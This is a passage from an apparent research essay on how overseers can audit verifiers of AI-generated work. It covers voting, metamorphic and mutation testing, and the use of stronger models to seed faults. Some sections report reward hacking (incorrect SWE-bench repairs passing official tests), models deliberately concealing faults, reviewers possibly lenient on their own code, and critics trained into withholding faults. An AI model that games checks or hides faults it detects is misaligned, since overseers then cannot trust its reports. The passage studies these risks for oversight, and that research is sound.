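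Comparing versions was still useful because majority voting removed mistakes that only one version made, though not those that versions shared. The worst single version failed 10,469 tests, but no group of three failed more than 419 when voting, and the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

An overseer would therefore do better to take the reference from a different model than to ask the same model twice, but this only partly solves the problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Majority voting achieved about 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

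### References that share their author's list of faults

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* avoids coincident errors by making the reference strict exactly where the other verifier is faulty. It builds pairs of verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls (the structured commands a model uses to operate other software) and code, and measures how often each verifier accepts wrong work, averaged over ten runs.

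| Work | Wrong cases per run | Correct cases per run | Faulty verifier accepted | Strict reference accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answers | 120 | 80 | 83.2% of wrong cases | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 0 | 86.9% of wrong cases | 0% |
| Code | 100 | 0 | 55.7% of wrong cases | 0% |

The strict verifiers' zero wrong acceptances follow mostly from the study's design. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* lists eleven bugs and pairs each with its fix. The faulty verifiers contain the bugs, the strict ones contain the fixes, and the generated cases test for the same kinds of fault. For example, the faulty verifier of tool calls overlooks duplicate fields, the strict one rejects them, and some of the test cases contain them. As the study added the fixes for tool calls one by one, the number of wrong acceptances fell from 437 out of 500 to 374, 187, 124, 62 and finally 0. This confirms that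 the fixes work against the listed faults, but it isn't evidence about any other fault.

For tool calls and code, the main test contained no correct work, so a verifier that rejected everything would also have scored zero. A separate test of 20 programs is more reassuring, because the strict verifier accepted all four correct programs and rejected the 16 wrong ones.

The study also ran some of its cases through existing tools that had not been built around its list of bugs. Math-verify, a widely used checker of mathematical answers, accepted all ten answers that contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer. That is an error only if the task requires a marked answer, which is McKeeman's caveat again. Another tool, jsonschema, failed to read any of the 80 wrong tool calls it received and rejected them all, so it seemed to agree perfectly with the strict reference.

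### Agreement with a reference judge

When a task has no strict reference, an overseer may use a language model as the reference. Rhodes (2026) tried this in *Not Self-Decidable* while studying which rules ordinary code can check. Code can easily check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" takes judgement.

Rhodes took 173 requirements from the EU AI Act and had a model write a check for each. A gate then admitted a requirement as checkable by code only if its check agreed with a reference judge on every case in a test set. Of the 43 requirements it admitted, 34 (79.1%) really were checkable.

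Much of that success came from requirements on which the judge gave the same verdict in every case. The gate admitted 16 of these, and all 16 were checkable. But a check that always returned that verdict without reading anything would agree with the judge perfectly, so agreement on these requirements carries no information. Rhodes's figures also imply that about 84% of all the requirements with a constant verdict, admitted or not, were checkable.

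The other 27 admitted requirements had varying verdicts, and 18 of them (66.7%) were checkable, compared with 62.2% of all requirements with varying verdicts. With only 27 cases, a difference of 4.4 points could easily be due to chance, so the gate may have done no better than choosing at random.

Rhodes concludes that agreement measured how well a check reproduced the judge's verdicts, not whether the requirement needs judgement. The judge may also miss the same faults as the models it is supposed to check. One weakness of the evidence is that a language model also labelled which requirements were truly checkable.

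### Agreement that somebody copied

Agreement is better evidence if the two sides reached it separately. Maji (2026) tested this in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, using the eligibility rules of clinical trials, such as limits on age or weight. One model wrote the rules as a formal specification in Dafny, and another wrote a program that decides who is eligible. Dafny then checked whether the program always matched the specification.

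At first, both models received the same list of facts extracted from the trial documents. Dafny verified 50 of 52 programs on the first attempt, and the specifications also passed a mutation test. Neither result was evidence that the facts were right, because the two models could not disagree about them.

Maji then had each model read the original text and withheld the specification's thresholds from the model that wrote the program. Even with the same model in both roles, only 54 of 91 programs (59.3%) matched the specification. In another 26.4% of cases, the two readings directly contradicted each other. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which asked for a literal reading in one role and an interpretive one in the other. The lower score is more useful because the overseer can use each disagreement to find a passage that at least one of the models may have misread.

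The new procedure left one way for a program to match without doing the work: it could call the specification and return its answer. When a weaker model wrote the programs, 13 of 91 matched, and one of the 13 had done this. Maji had software search the programs for this shortcut, and removing the case lowered the agreement rate from 14.3% to 13.2%.

This audit distinguishes copied agreement from independent agreement only for a shortcut that Maji had thought of. A program that obtained the specification's answer less directly would still have counted as agreeing independently. Maji also had no correct readings to compare with, so two models that misread a passage in the same way would have passed.

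### Changing a case without changing the right verdict

Metamorphic testing needs only one verifier. The overseer runs it on a case, changes the case in a way that cannot affect the right verdict, and runs it again. If the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

For example, adding 1 to every number in the input and the output cannot make a correctly sorted list incorrect. The re-sorting verifier that treats numbers as text accepts [8, 9] as the sorted version of [9, 8]. After the addition, it rejects [9, 10] as the sorted version of [10, 9]. The overseer has proved that the verifier is faulty without suspecting that it treats numbers as text.

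The order-only verifier passes this test because it wrongly accepts the empty list both before and after the addition. Metamorphic testing can find an error only if the verifier is wrong before the change and right after it, or the reverse.

Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, mapped such regions for some of the faulty launch programs. They were solid patches of widely varying size in which every input caused a failure. Moving the radar points very slightly could take an input out of a patch, and larger moves were more likely to do so, but how well this worked differed widely from fault to fault. When a verifier lacks a whole clause, the patch may be so large that no harmless change leads out of it.

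Rhodes found the same limit after replacing the reference judge with tests of how a check behaves. The new gate required a check to rely on records that the AI agent could not alter. It also required the check's verdict to respond to changes in those records but stay the same when software reworded them. Of 73 rules for an AI agent that handles credit, the gate admitted 20. Of those, 17 (85%) were checkable, compared with 67% of all the rules. However, a check could pass the gate while enforcing only part of its rule. For example, one check covered only one of its rule's three clauses.

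### Why false acceptances are harder to certify

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), the largest of these audits, collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers of mathematical answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop after a fraction. Each verifier then judged whether the rewritten answer matched the original. A rejection is certainly wrong, even if the original was not the right answer to its problem.

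The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers in formats they were said to handle. Two settings of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. The setting that rejected the answer was always wrong, so nobody had to examine each disagreement, as ordinary differential testing would require. With the default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, although earlier reports had attributed failures to the difficulty of reading mathematical notation.

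These errors are all false rejections. Rewriting a correct answer without changing its meaning produces another correct answer, so this test can't show that a verifier accepts wrong ones. Rewriting a wrong answer produces another wrong answer, and a verifier that accepts both looks consistent. If it accepts only one, it has made a false acceptance, but an overseer who doesn't know that the answer is wrong can't tell whether the acceptance or the rejection is the mistake.

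To prove that a verifier has accepted a wrong answer, the overseer usually needs a change that is sure to make a correct answer wrong. Xin added 1 to correct answers or subtracted 1 from them, and three of the four verifiers rejected every changed answer. The fourth rejected them all when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted them all from 10,000 upwards, because it allowed an error of 0.01% and so treated 10,001 as equal to 10,000. This fault was real and rather surprising, but finding it took a deliberate error, as in mutation testing. The result doesn't show how often the verifiers accept other wrong answers.

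It is also harder to make a change that is certain to introduce an error in more complicated work. Renaming a variable throughout a program, if done properly, leaves its behaviour unchanged. Changing a line may break the program, or it may produce an equivalent mutant, which behaves the same as the original and is still correct.

Checks can reveal some false acceptances without anyone specifying how an answer might be wrong. For example, no list can be the sorted version of both [3, 1, 2] and [3, 1, 5], because the two inputs contain different numbers. If a verifier accepts the same output for both, at least one acceptance is false. The order-only verifier fails this test with any ordered output, including the empty list, because it doesn't use the input. A verifier that checks only order and length also fails if the output is [1, 2, 3].

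The overseer only has to know that lists with different numbers require different outputs, and doesn't have to think of lost or repeated numbers. But this check relies on every list having exactly one correct sorted version. In other tasks, "yes" can be the right answer to two different questions, and one repair can fix two different bugs, so accepting the same answer twice is often not evidence of a fault.

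## Using a stronger model to generate faults the overseer did not think of

Mutation operators change a program wherever a rule applies, regardless of what the verifier checks. A language model can instead read the verifier, look for what it fails to check, and write faulty work that passes as a result. If the model is more capable than the overseer, it may find gaps the overseer would not have thought of.

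The overseer gives the stronger model the specification, a correct piece of work and the existing checks. The model proposes a faulty version that should pass those checks, and a tool runs the checks on it. The last step is to confirm that the version is faulty, because work that passes every check may be correct.

In the sorting example, the model would receive the task description, the insertion sort program and the order-only verifier. Since the verifier never uses the input, the model could propose the program that always returns an empty list, with the input [3, 1, 2] and the output [] as a witness. It could also add the line that leaves any list beginning with 7, 1, 9 unsorted and supply an input that triggers it.

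### How often models find gaps

Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* with five language models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. Each model saw the task, a correct solution and the original tests (on average 7.7 per task in HumanEval and 3 in MBPP), and had one attempt to write a subtly wrong version of the solution that passed those tests. In a second condition, the model did not see the tests.

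Kiele and colleagues confirmed the faults using EvalPlus, which extends the two collections with about 80 and 35 times as many tests. The models never saw the added tests. A fault counted as verified if the faulty version passed all the original tests and failed at least one of the added ones. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a verified fault.

| Model | HumanEval, tests shown | HumanEval, tests hidden | MBPP, tests shown | MBPP, tests hidden |
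|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.8% | 12.2% | 79.1% | 23.0% |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Mini | 81.1% | 11.6% | 73.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 20.7% | 72.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.5% | 17.1% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 31.7% | 5.5% | 38.9% | 9.5% |

Even the weakest model did better when it could see the tests than any model did without seeing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no trouble writing bugs when it could not see the HumanEval tests, but the tests caught 143 of its 164 faulty versions.

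The rule-based tool mutmut had much lower rates of verified faults, at 4.4% on HumanEval and 5.7% on MBPP. These rates understate how many faults it produced, because it made many mutants per task. On HumanEval it produced 126 verified faults from 2,841 mutants, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 144 from 164 attempts. Gemini's faults weren't clearly subtler. Its main advantage was that a much larger share of its output was worth running. GPT 5.1 Codex Mini took 36.6 seconds per verified fault on HumanEval, compared with 54.0 for mutmut.

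When Kiele and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro why an attempt had failed and allowed two more, its success rate on HumanEval rose to 98.2% when it could see the tests and from 12.2% to 83.5% when it could not. The feedback revealed the input on which an attempt had failed, so the model had some information about the tests even when it could not see them. The rates were also this high partly because the original tests were thin. Kiele and colleagues did not vary the number of tests, so the results don't show how well a model would do against a thorough verifier.

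The approach also works on hardware. *BugGen* (Jasper, Luu and colleagues, 2025) used a group of language-model agents to insert bugs into chip designs. On one small design, it compared the agents with Certitude, a commercial tool that makes rule-based changes. The agents and Certitude each produced 169 changes that compiled. The design's existing tests missed 36 of the agents' changes and only 2 of Certitude's.

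The 36 mutants are less conclusive than Kiele and colleagues' verified faults, because nobody checked whether they changed what the design does, and some may be equivalent mutants. The agents also chose from eight kinds of change that people had listed, such as a missing assignment or a loop that starts in the wrong place. The model decided where and how to apply them, so it went beyond what its designers had thought of more in the details than in the kinds of fault.

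### Wrong outputs as a test of specifications

A model can also propose wrong outputs without writing a faulty program. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such outputs to test whether Dafny specifications are strict enough. A language model suggested inputs, the program ran on them, and the model then replaced each output with a wrong one that a weak specification might allow.

For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5. The model suggested 14 (the sum), 100 and 3 as wrong outputs. For an empty list, where the program returns −1, it suggested 99. One plausible specification required the list to be non-empty and the result to be at least as large as every number in it. This specification rejected only the 3, because 14 and 100 are at least as large as every number in the list, and the 99 was for an empty list, which the specification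 didn't cover.

In another case, a program reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. Its specification required a matching item to exist whenever the program answered yes, but never required the program to answer yes. A program that always answered no would therefore have satisfied it, much as the empty list satisfies the order-only verifier. The specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs.

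Building 58,256 such tests for 5,002 programs cost only about $250, partly because confirmation was automatic. Each program always returns the same output for the same input, so any other output is certainly not what the program produces.

But an output that differs from the program's is wrong only if the program is right. Suppose Huang and colleagues' method started from the sorting program that always returns an empty list. It would then count [1, 2, 3] as a wrong output for the input [3, 1, 2], and would credit a specification for rejecting it. Huang and colleagues state that they measure how tightly a specification describes the program, not whether it captures what anyone intended. The method therefore suits an overseer who already has a trustworthy program and wants to test a specification, but not one who needs the specification to judge the program.

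### Whether the faults resemble real ones

A fault that gets past the verifier is more useful if something like it could occur in practice. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and Deng, 2024) compared model-written and rule-based mutants using 851 real bugs in Java programs. The best model-based approaches had a real-bug detection rate of 76.5%, compared with 44.2% for rule-based ones.

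Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, define this rate as the share of bug-revealing tests that also kill at least one mutant. They extended the comparison to 1,991 bugs and raised the rate from 57.9% with the earlier approach to 92.6%, partly by showing the model similar bugs from a set of 130,000 that people had fixed. Some of this gain came from generating more mutants, since a test counts if it kills just one. But the rate still rose from 78% to 93% on one collection of bugs for which both approaches, using the largest model, produced about 23,000 mutants.

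A typical mutant was much less like the real bug. If A is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and B the set that fail on the bug, the study's measure of similarity is

|A ∩ B| / √(|A| · |B|).

This score is 1 if the bug and the mutant make exactly the same tests fail. It is 1/√4, or 0.5, if the bug makes one test fail and the mutant makes that test and three others fail. The average was only 0.38, up from 0.26 for the earlier approach. A model that writes many faults will therefore usually include one close to a given real bug, but most of the others will be quite different from it.

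These are all bugs that people made, and an overseer may be more concerned with mistakes made by AI systems. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve language models chip designs to review, one at a time, along with their specifications. For 42 designs, Mahmud had both a rule-based mutant and a version with a real bug. Most of the real bugs were mistakes that language models had made while trying to write correct code. Across 504 reviews of each kind, the reviewers missed the real bug 28 times and the mutant 9 times. Mahmud suggests that a mutant alters one visible detail, while a model's own bug is in code that the model wrote to look right.

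Both rates are low, but one is three times the other, so using mutants as seeded errors would make the reviewers' miss rate look like a third of its true value. Faults taken from a model's failed attempts at the task are probably better seeds than rule-based changes, at least when the work being judged also comes from a model.

### Which bugs agents notice

A model can also search existing work for faults, and the results give some idea of how the faults it finds differ from those people find. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, working as coding agents, to find bugs in 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025. They compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that were already present then and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

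Even in the best configuration, the agents found only 20.8% of these, and in every configuration at least 90% of findings matched no fix. Most of the unmatched findings seem to have been real bugs. A panel of language models, instructed to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input, confirmed 84% of those it reached a verdict on.

The agents' bugs also differed in kind:

| Kind of bug | Share of agents' findings | Share of maintainers' fixes |
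|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| Degenerate value not handled, such as an empty list | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| No code for one kind of input the program should support | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 0.7% | 5.1% |

People also fixed more bugs that appear only in a particular environment (10.8%, compared with 4.7% for agents) or that someone has to see in the program's visual output (3.8% to 0.7%). Paina and colleagues suggest that people notice failures when they use software, whereas the agents mostly read code. Several of the kinds of bug that agents under-reported are omissions, which fits the earlier findings that models detect wrong entries more often than missing ones. But agents over-reported one kind of omission, the failure to reset a program's state.

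Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers, at their current pace, would leave more than two thirds of the valid bugs the agents found unfixed for at least ten years. This is encouraging for an overseer who wants faults that people don't usually think of, but the maintainers may have known about some of these bugs and lacked the time to fix them, or thought them unimportant.

The different models also found a similar mix of bug types. When all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found a particular maintainer-fixed bug, another model had an 87% chance of finding it too, compared with 5% when none of the runs found it. Asking several models for faults therefore adds less variety than you would expect from the number of models.

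### What confirms that a proposed fault is a fault

A model that is asked for a bug doesn't always produce one. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe ACH, a system that Meta uses to strengthen its software tests. When they read 381 of ACH's mutants by hand, they found 137 (36%) that behaved exactly like the original code. In many cases the model had only inserted a comment marking a bug and left the code unchanged. But Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation*, found that for control systems, models wrote fewer mutants that behaved like the original than hand-made rules did.

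ACH deals with the problem by requiring a test that exposes each fault. An engineer describes a concern, such as privacy, usually with an example of a past fault. A language model writes similar faults, called mutants, that the existing tests don't catch, then writes a test for each. ACH keeps the test only if it passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. A mutant with such a test can't be equivalent to the original code, so engineers review the tests and never have to judge the mutants.

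Meta ran ACH on 10,795 pieces of its apps' code. The model classified 4,660 mutants as real changes in behaviour, but ACH produced only 571 tests from them. For most of the rest, it was unclear whether the mutant was harmless or the model had failed to find a test that would catch it. In trials, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but considered only 36% relevant to privacy. Many of the others covered awkward cases that the engineers were glad to have tested. Because the engineers had named privacy in advance, ACH mostly generated faults in a category they had already thought of, but the tests for awkward cases went beyond it.

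A test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant proves that the two differ, but not that the original is right. If the original leaks private data, a test that passes on it may help preserve the leak. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* cites a study in which writing tests from faulty code lowered their fault detection from 25% to about 14%, because the tests inherited the code's faults.

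The same 2026 paper points out that a test with a wrong expectation passes on faulty code, so judging tests by whether they pass rewards the mistake.

Where a trusted solution exists, it removes this doubt. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), a model earns a reward for writing a test that a known correct solution passes and a wrong program fails. On one difficult contest problem, three of 32 generated programs passed all the public tests, and one new test from the model showed that two of those three were wrong.

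In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for incorrect repairs to 49 of the approved SWE-bench tasks. At least one incorrect repair passed the official tests on 14 of the tasks (28.6%). The first attempt passed on nine of these, and a later attempt passed on the other five after the model had seen why earlier ones failed.

This is far above the 26 in 500 that *Veritas* reports for the same set of tasks. A deliberate search should find more weak tests than ordinary use does, but Rajan also counted every repair that passed as a success, without separately checking that it was wrong. Some of those repairs may have been correct by accident. As indirect support, Rajan reports that 134 AI systems passed the 14 flagged tasks about 14 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. However, all 134 were tested on the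 same 49 tasks, and the flagged ones came from just two projects, so this evidence is weaker than the number of systems suggests.

Rajan then had a model write new tests to block the wrong repairs on 11 tasks. Another model read these tests and marked 10 of the 11 tasks as fixed. When Rajan ran a sample of eight approved tests, only one worked as intended, and six failed on the correct solution. One of those six required a function to decode HTML symbols when its purpose is to encode them. Rajan therefore added a step that ran every new test on the correct solution first. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed and had to be discarded.

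With this filter and repeated attempts, the process fixed 9 of the 11 tasks. The filter showed only that the remaining tests accepted the correct solution, so the figure still depends partly on the model's judgment of whether those tests would reject the wrong repair.

An overseer has good reason to check the faults a model reports, because many could be false. In Mahmud's study, the twelve reviewers rejected correct chip designs 325 times out of 1,368, or about 24%. They misapplied rules of the hardware language and invented requirements that weren't in the specification.

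People can sometimes confirm a fault without a reference solution. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes tests that a model writes when an engineer is about to change some code. If a test reveals a change in behaviour, the engineer only has to say whether that change was intended, which is much easier than reading the test or predicting the fault. The engineer can do this because they know what the code change was for. An overseer of unfamiliar work may not know what the work was meant to do.

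### From imagined to recognisable faults

If a version meant to be faulty passes both the original tests and Kiele and colleagues' extended tests, it might be equivalent to the correct solution, or it might contain a fault that neither set catches. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 65 such versions across the two collections when it could see the original tests.

One of the researchers read all 65 and judged that 49 had real faults, 9 were equivalent and 7 were ambiguous. One real fault appeared only when a program counted occurrences of an empty piece of text, which no test had tried. One ambiguous case involved merging three dictionaries without instructions on which value to keep when the same key appears twice. Although the extended tests were dozens of times as numerous as the originals, they missed 49 of the 492 faults (about 10%) that either the tests or the researcher identified.

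A fault may lie outside the overseer's concepts, such as two swapped letters in the alphabetical order of a language the overseer can't read. If the people who wrote the hidden tests don't know the alphabet either, the faulty version will pass their tests and be counted as undetermined. Someone reviewing the undetermined cases will probably call it ambiguous or harmless.

Faults that nobody on the overseer's side can recognise would therefore end up among the equivalent and ambiguous mutants, and nothing in the results would distinguish them. Reading the undetermined cases is still worthwhile, since three quarters of Kiele and colleagues' undetermined cases turned out to be faults a person could recognise. But the number left over after reading is not an estimate of the number of unrecognisable faults.

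Paina and colleagues also had undetermined cases. A person graded 180 of the agents' findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. On 49 of them, the person, the panel or both reached no conclusion. The person and the panel agreed on 93% of the other 131. This high agreement is reassuring only about findings that people and models can settle.

The general argument doesn't depend on how capable the model is. The model may propose faults that the overseer can't recognise even from a witness. If the overseer accepts only proposals with a convincing witness, every accepted fault is one the overseer can recognise. If the overseer also accepts proposals without one, the list may include faults the overseer can't recognise, but the overseer can't separate them from the model's mistakes. The overseer could separate them using a trusted reference, such as a native speaker's sorting program for the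 names, but would then be relying on the reference instead of recognising the fault.

A stronger model that supplies a witness can therefore extend an audit from faults the auditor imagined to faults the auditor can recognise. This is a substantial gain, and it contradicts one part of the relocation thesis, that an audit can't go beyond what the auditor imagined. The best witnesses take almost no expertise to judge, such as a proof of an obvious falsehood that a proof checker has accepted.

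Finding faults this way doesn't show how many remain, because the faults a model proposes aren't a random sample. Comparing several runs doesn't solve this. In Paina and colleagues' study, runs of GPT-5.6 Luna tended to find the same bugs. About 57% of the findings from one run also appeared in another, so capture–recapture would suggest that each run finds about 57% of all the bugs, but a run found only 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers went on to fix.

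If the model reports no faults, some may still remain, because it may have missed them or found them and not reported them.

### Whether the overseer can learn to recognise more

One reply is that R isn't fixed. An overseer who can't recognise a fault today might recognise it if given an explanation, a better tool, or the problem divided into smaller parts.

Explanation helps in some cases. The model could point the overseer to a published alphabet for the unfamiliar language. The overseer could then look up the two letters and see that the names are out of order as easily as they could see that [3, 1, 2] is not sorted. Engineers in the first trial of ACH said seeing an example of the fault made it much easier to understand what a test did.

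An explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is right. Mahmud examined 1,309 cases in which a model had correctly called a chip design faulty. In 94% of them, the explanation identified the real defect. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the faulty designs faulty but explained only 41% of them correctly. The judges who graded these explanations could see the correct design and the failed simulation, which an overseer often can't. Without that information, an overseer could believe in a defect that doesn't exist.

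The alphabet example avoids this because the overseer can check the rule in a source the model didn't write. An explanation enlarges R only if the overseer can check its steps. An overseer that has to accept a step because the model is persuasive is trusting the model and hasn't learned to recognise the fault.

Tools can replace a difficult judgement with an easier one. Running a test on a correct solution to see whether it passes is easier than judging by reading whether the test is sound, which the model that approved Rajan's broken tests failed to do. Tools need checking too. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of designs in which a simulator had passed one and failed the other. In six pairs, the "faulty" design worked exactly like the correct one and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers appeared to miss. Before Mahmud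 removed them, most reviewers seemed to have a blind spot for one source of bugs, when in fact they had been right.

Dividing the work can make faults much easier to find. When Paina and colleagues asked an agent to audit a whole project, it found less than 1% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. They then split the projects into 740 small groups of files and had the agent audit each group separately, with access to the rest of the project. This raised the share of bugs that Claude Sonnet 5 found from 0.6% to 5.3%, and better instructions and background information raised it to 7.9%. The experiment only tested finding faults, but people probably recognise them more easily in small pieces too. For example, an overseer can't see at a glance whether a list of a million numbers is sorted correctly, but can use simple tools to check that it is in order and that each number occurs as often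 as it did in the input.

Those two checks are enough only because together they cover everything that sorting requires. An overseer who instead checked the order of the first half, the order of the second half and the point where they meet would get three correct results and still accept an empty list. Decomposition makes each part easier to judge, but someone still has to recognise whether the parts add up to the whole task. Most people can do this for sorting once they see the two checks side by side, but for a large program or a scientific argument it may take as much understanding as judging the work itself.

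## Whether the stronger model reports the faults it can find

Suppose an overseer asks a stronger model to find wrong outputs that the order-only verifier accepts, and the model reports none. The model may be unable to think of the fault. It may share a blind spot with the system that wrote the verifier, for example because both treat sorting only as a matter of order. Or it may be able to tell that an empty list is wrong and still not report it.

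The overseer sees the same empty report in each case, but the remedies differ. A more capable model may think of more faults, and a model from another developer may not share the blind spot. Neither model helps much if it has no reason to report the faults it finds.

### Faults the model misses

Models often simply miss faults. The coding agents that Paina and colleagues tested missed most of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. It is harder to tell how many faults a reviewer misses because it shares a blind spot with the author.

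*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code. When tested on known issues in the company's code, the reviewer found a larger share of them in code written by people than in code written by the model, and its results on the model's code fell faster when it had less time to reason. A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, but the model's mistakes may just be harder to spot. That second explanation is worth taking seriously because Zhang's two judges did about as badly on each other's programs as on their own.

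A different reviewer may still miss the same faults, since the programs that Ron and colleagues collected from different agent systems often failed in the same ways.

Taking a majority vote over several runs of one model corrects mistakes it makes occasionally, but not those it usually makes. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check individual steps of mathematical solutions, then compared its verdicts with their own on 788 steps. A single check agreed with the researchers on 76% of the steps, and a majority vote over 16 checks agreed on 89%. The remaining 11% should mostly be steps that the model usually gets wrong, along with any that the researchers misjudged.

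### Faults the model detects but doesn't explain

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tried to measure whether models can detect flaws that they don't put into words. They trained language models to write summaries, rate whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques. People who saw the critiques found 45% of the flaws that other people had deliberately hidden in summaries, compared with 27% for people without them.

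To measure the gap, the researchers had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both answers, people judged how serious the valid criticisms were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious criticisms. If the first method picks better answers than the second, the model's ratings must reflect some information that is missing from its critiques.

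For summaries, selecting answers by the ratings gave better answers than selecting them by the critiques, and the gap was about the same size in small and large models. The same was true of a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Critiques can do better because somebody checks each one, so a model can offer a criticism even when its confidence is low.

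A model can show a positive gap without hiding anything. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise from an answer's style who wrote it, and guess that it is flawed because that person's answers tend to be, without detecting any particular flaw. Their models also learned by imitating human-written examples, so they had no obvious incentive to conceal flaws. The gap therefore looks more like an inability to put flaws into words than a refusal to report them.

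Later systems also leave out suspected faults because their developers want them to. Trębacz and colleagues found that programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so they accepted that theirs would miss some real bugs. They describe a comment's value as the expected benefit of a correct finding, minus the cost of checking it and the expected cost of a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the finding is correct, S the benefit if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the cost of a false alarm. The comment is worth making if

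p·S − V − (1 − p)·F > 0, or equivalently p > (V + F)/(S + F).

With S = 10, V = 2 and F = 5, the reviewer should not report any fault that it considers less than 47% likely. A clean report then shows only that the reviewer found no fault it considered at least that likely. Users can lower this threshold by asking for as many findings as possible, and an overseer auditing a verifier would usually want to.

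### Faults the model conceals

A model can deliberately conceal things, at least when it is trained to, as Marks and colleagues did for their auditing game. But that example doesn't show how often ordinary training produces concealment.

Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs that their reviewer had learned to be lenient on its own code. They acknowledge that there is "no clean direct measurement" of this, so they compared how often code authors made changes in response to its comments. Code authors did so for 46% of comments on code written entirely by the model and 53% of comments on code written by people. The researchers considered these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight had not weakened much. However, the rates cover only faults that the reviewer reported. A reviewer that withheld its most serious findings could still do well on this measure if its other comments were useful.

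### Paying a critic for confirmed faults

One way to give a model a reason to report faults is to reward it for each one that somebody can confirm. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by training two language models against each other, a generator that does the work and a critic that looks for an error in it.

One of their tasks was to write short biographies:

1. The generator writes a biography.
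2. The critic names the sentence most likely to contain an error and states the false claim.
3. A separate program, the validator, checks that the sentence really makes that claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. If it is true, or the sentence doesn't make it, the critic earns 0 and the generator 1.
5. Training makes each model more likely to produce the kind of output that earned it a reward.

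In principle, a good enough critic can replace a complete list of requirements. Let R(a, c) be 1 if the work a meets requirement c, and 0 otherwise. The work is correct only if the smallest value of R(a, c) over all requirements is 1. A critic that always named a violated requirement when there was one would therefore give the generator the same reward as checking every requirement, and nobody would have to list them.

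The method worked well for eight-sentence biographies. It raised one model's share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every claim reached 86.7% with almost six times as many checks.

Real critics fall well short of the ideal. Late in training, about 60% of the claims the critic named as errors were true, even though the finished biographies still contained three to five false claims on average. A biography can therefore contain several errors and still earn the full reward. When the critic fails to find an error, this shows only that one informed guess was wrong.

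Critics also become less effective if they stop learning. In a second task, where the critic proposed test inputs for programs, Wu and colleagues froze the critic and found that the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. A critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The generator had learned to avoid the tests that the frozen critic proposed most often, partly by simplifying its programs. A fall in reported faults can therefore mean that the generator has adapted to the critic rather than improved its work.

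The critic is rewarded only for faults that the validator can confirm. For programs, the validator runs the critic's input through a reference solution and compares the output with that of the generator's program. If both programs contain the same fault, the outputs match, so the generator earns the reward and the critic earns nothing for a correct finding. Training then makes the critic less likely to report such faults, which can lead it to withhold faults without any intent to deceive.

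Wu and colleagues partly guarded against this. The model that wrote their references was also one of the models they trained, so they repeated the experiment with references from GPT-4o, which comes from another developer. With GPT-4o's references, training raised the average score on programming benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.5, almost the same as the 56.6 reached with the original references. But both sets of references could still share a mistake, and a faulty validator can make the generator worse. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts on biographies with random ones, training left the generator slightly less accurate than before.

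### What DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards

A critic that gives an overall score can earn a reward for the right score with the wrong reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, encountered this problem when they trained a verifier of mathematical proofs. The verifier reads a proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. At first, its reward depended on how close its score, s′, was to a score from human experts, s:

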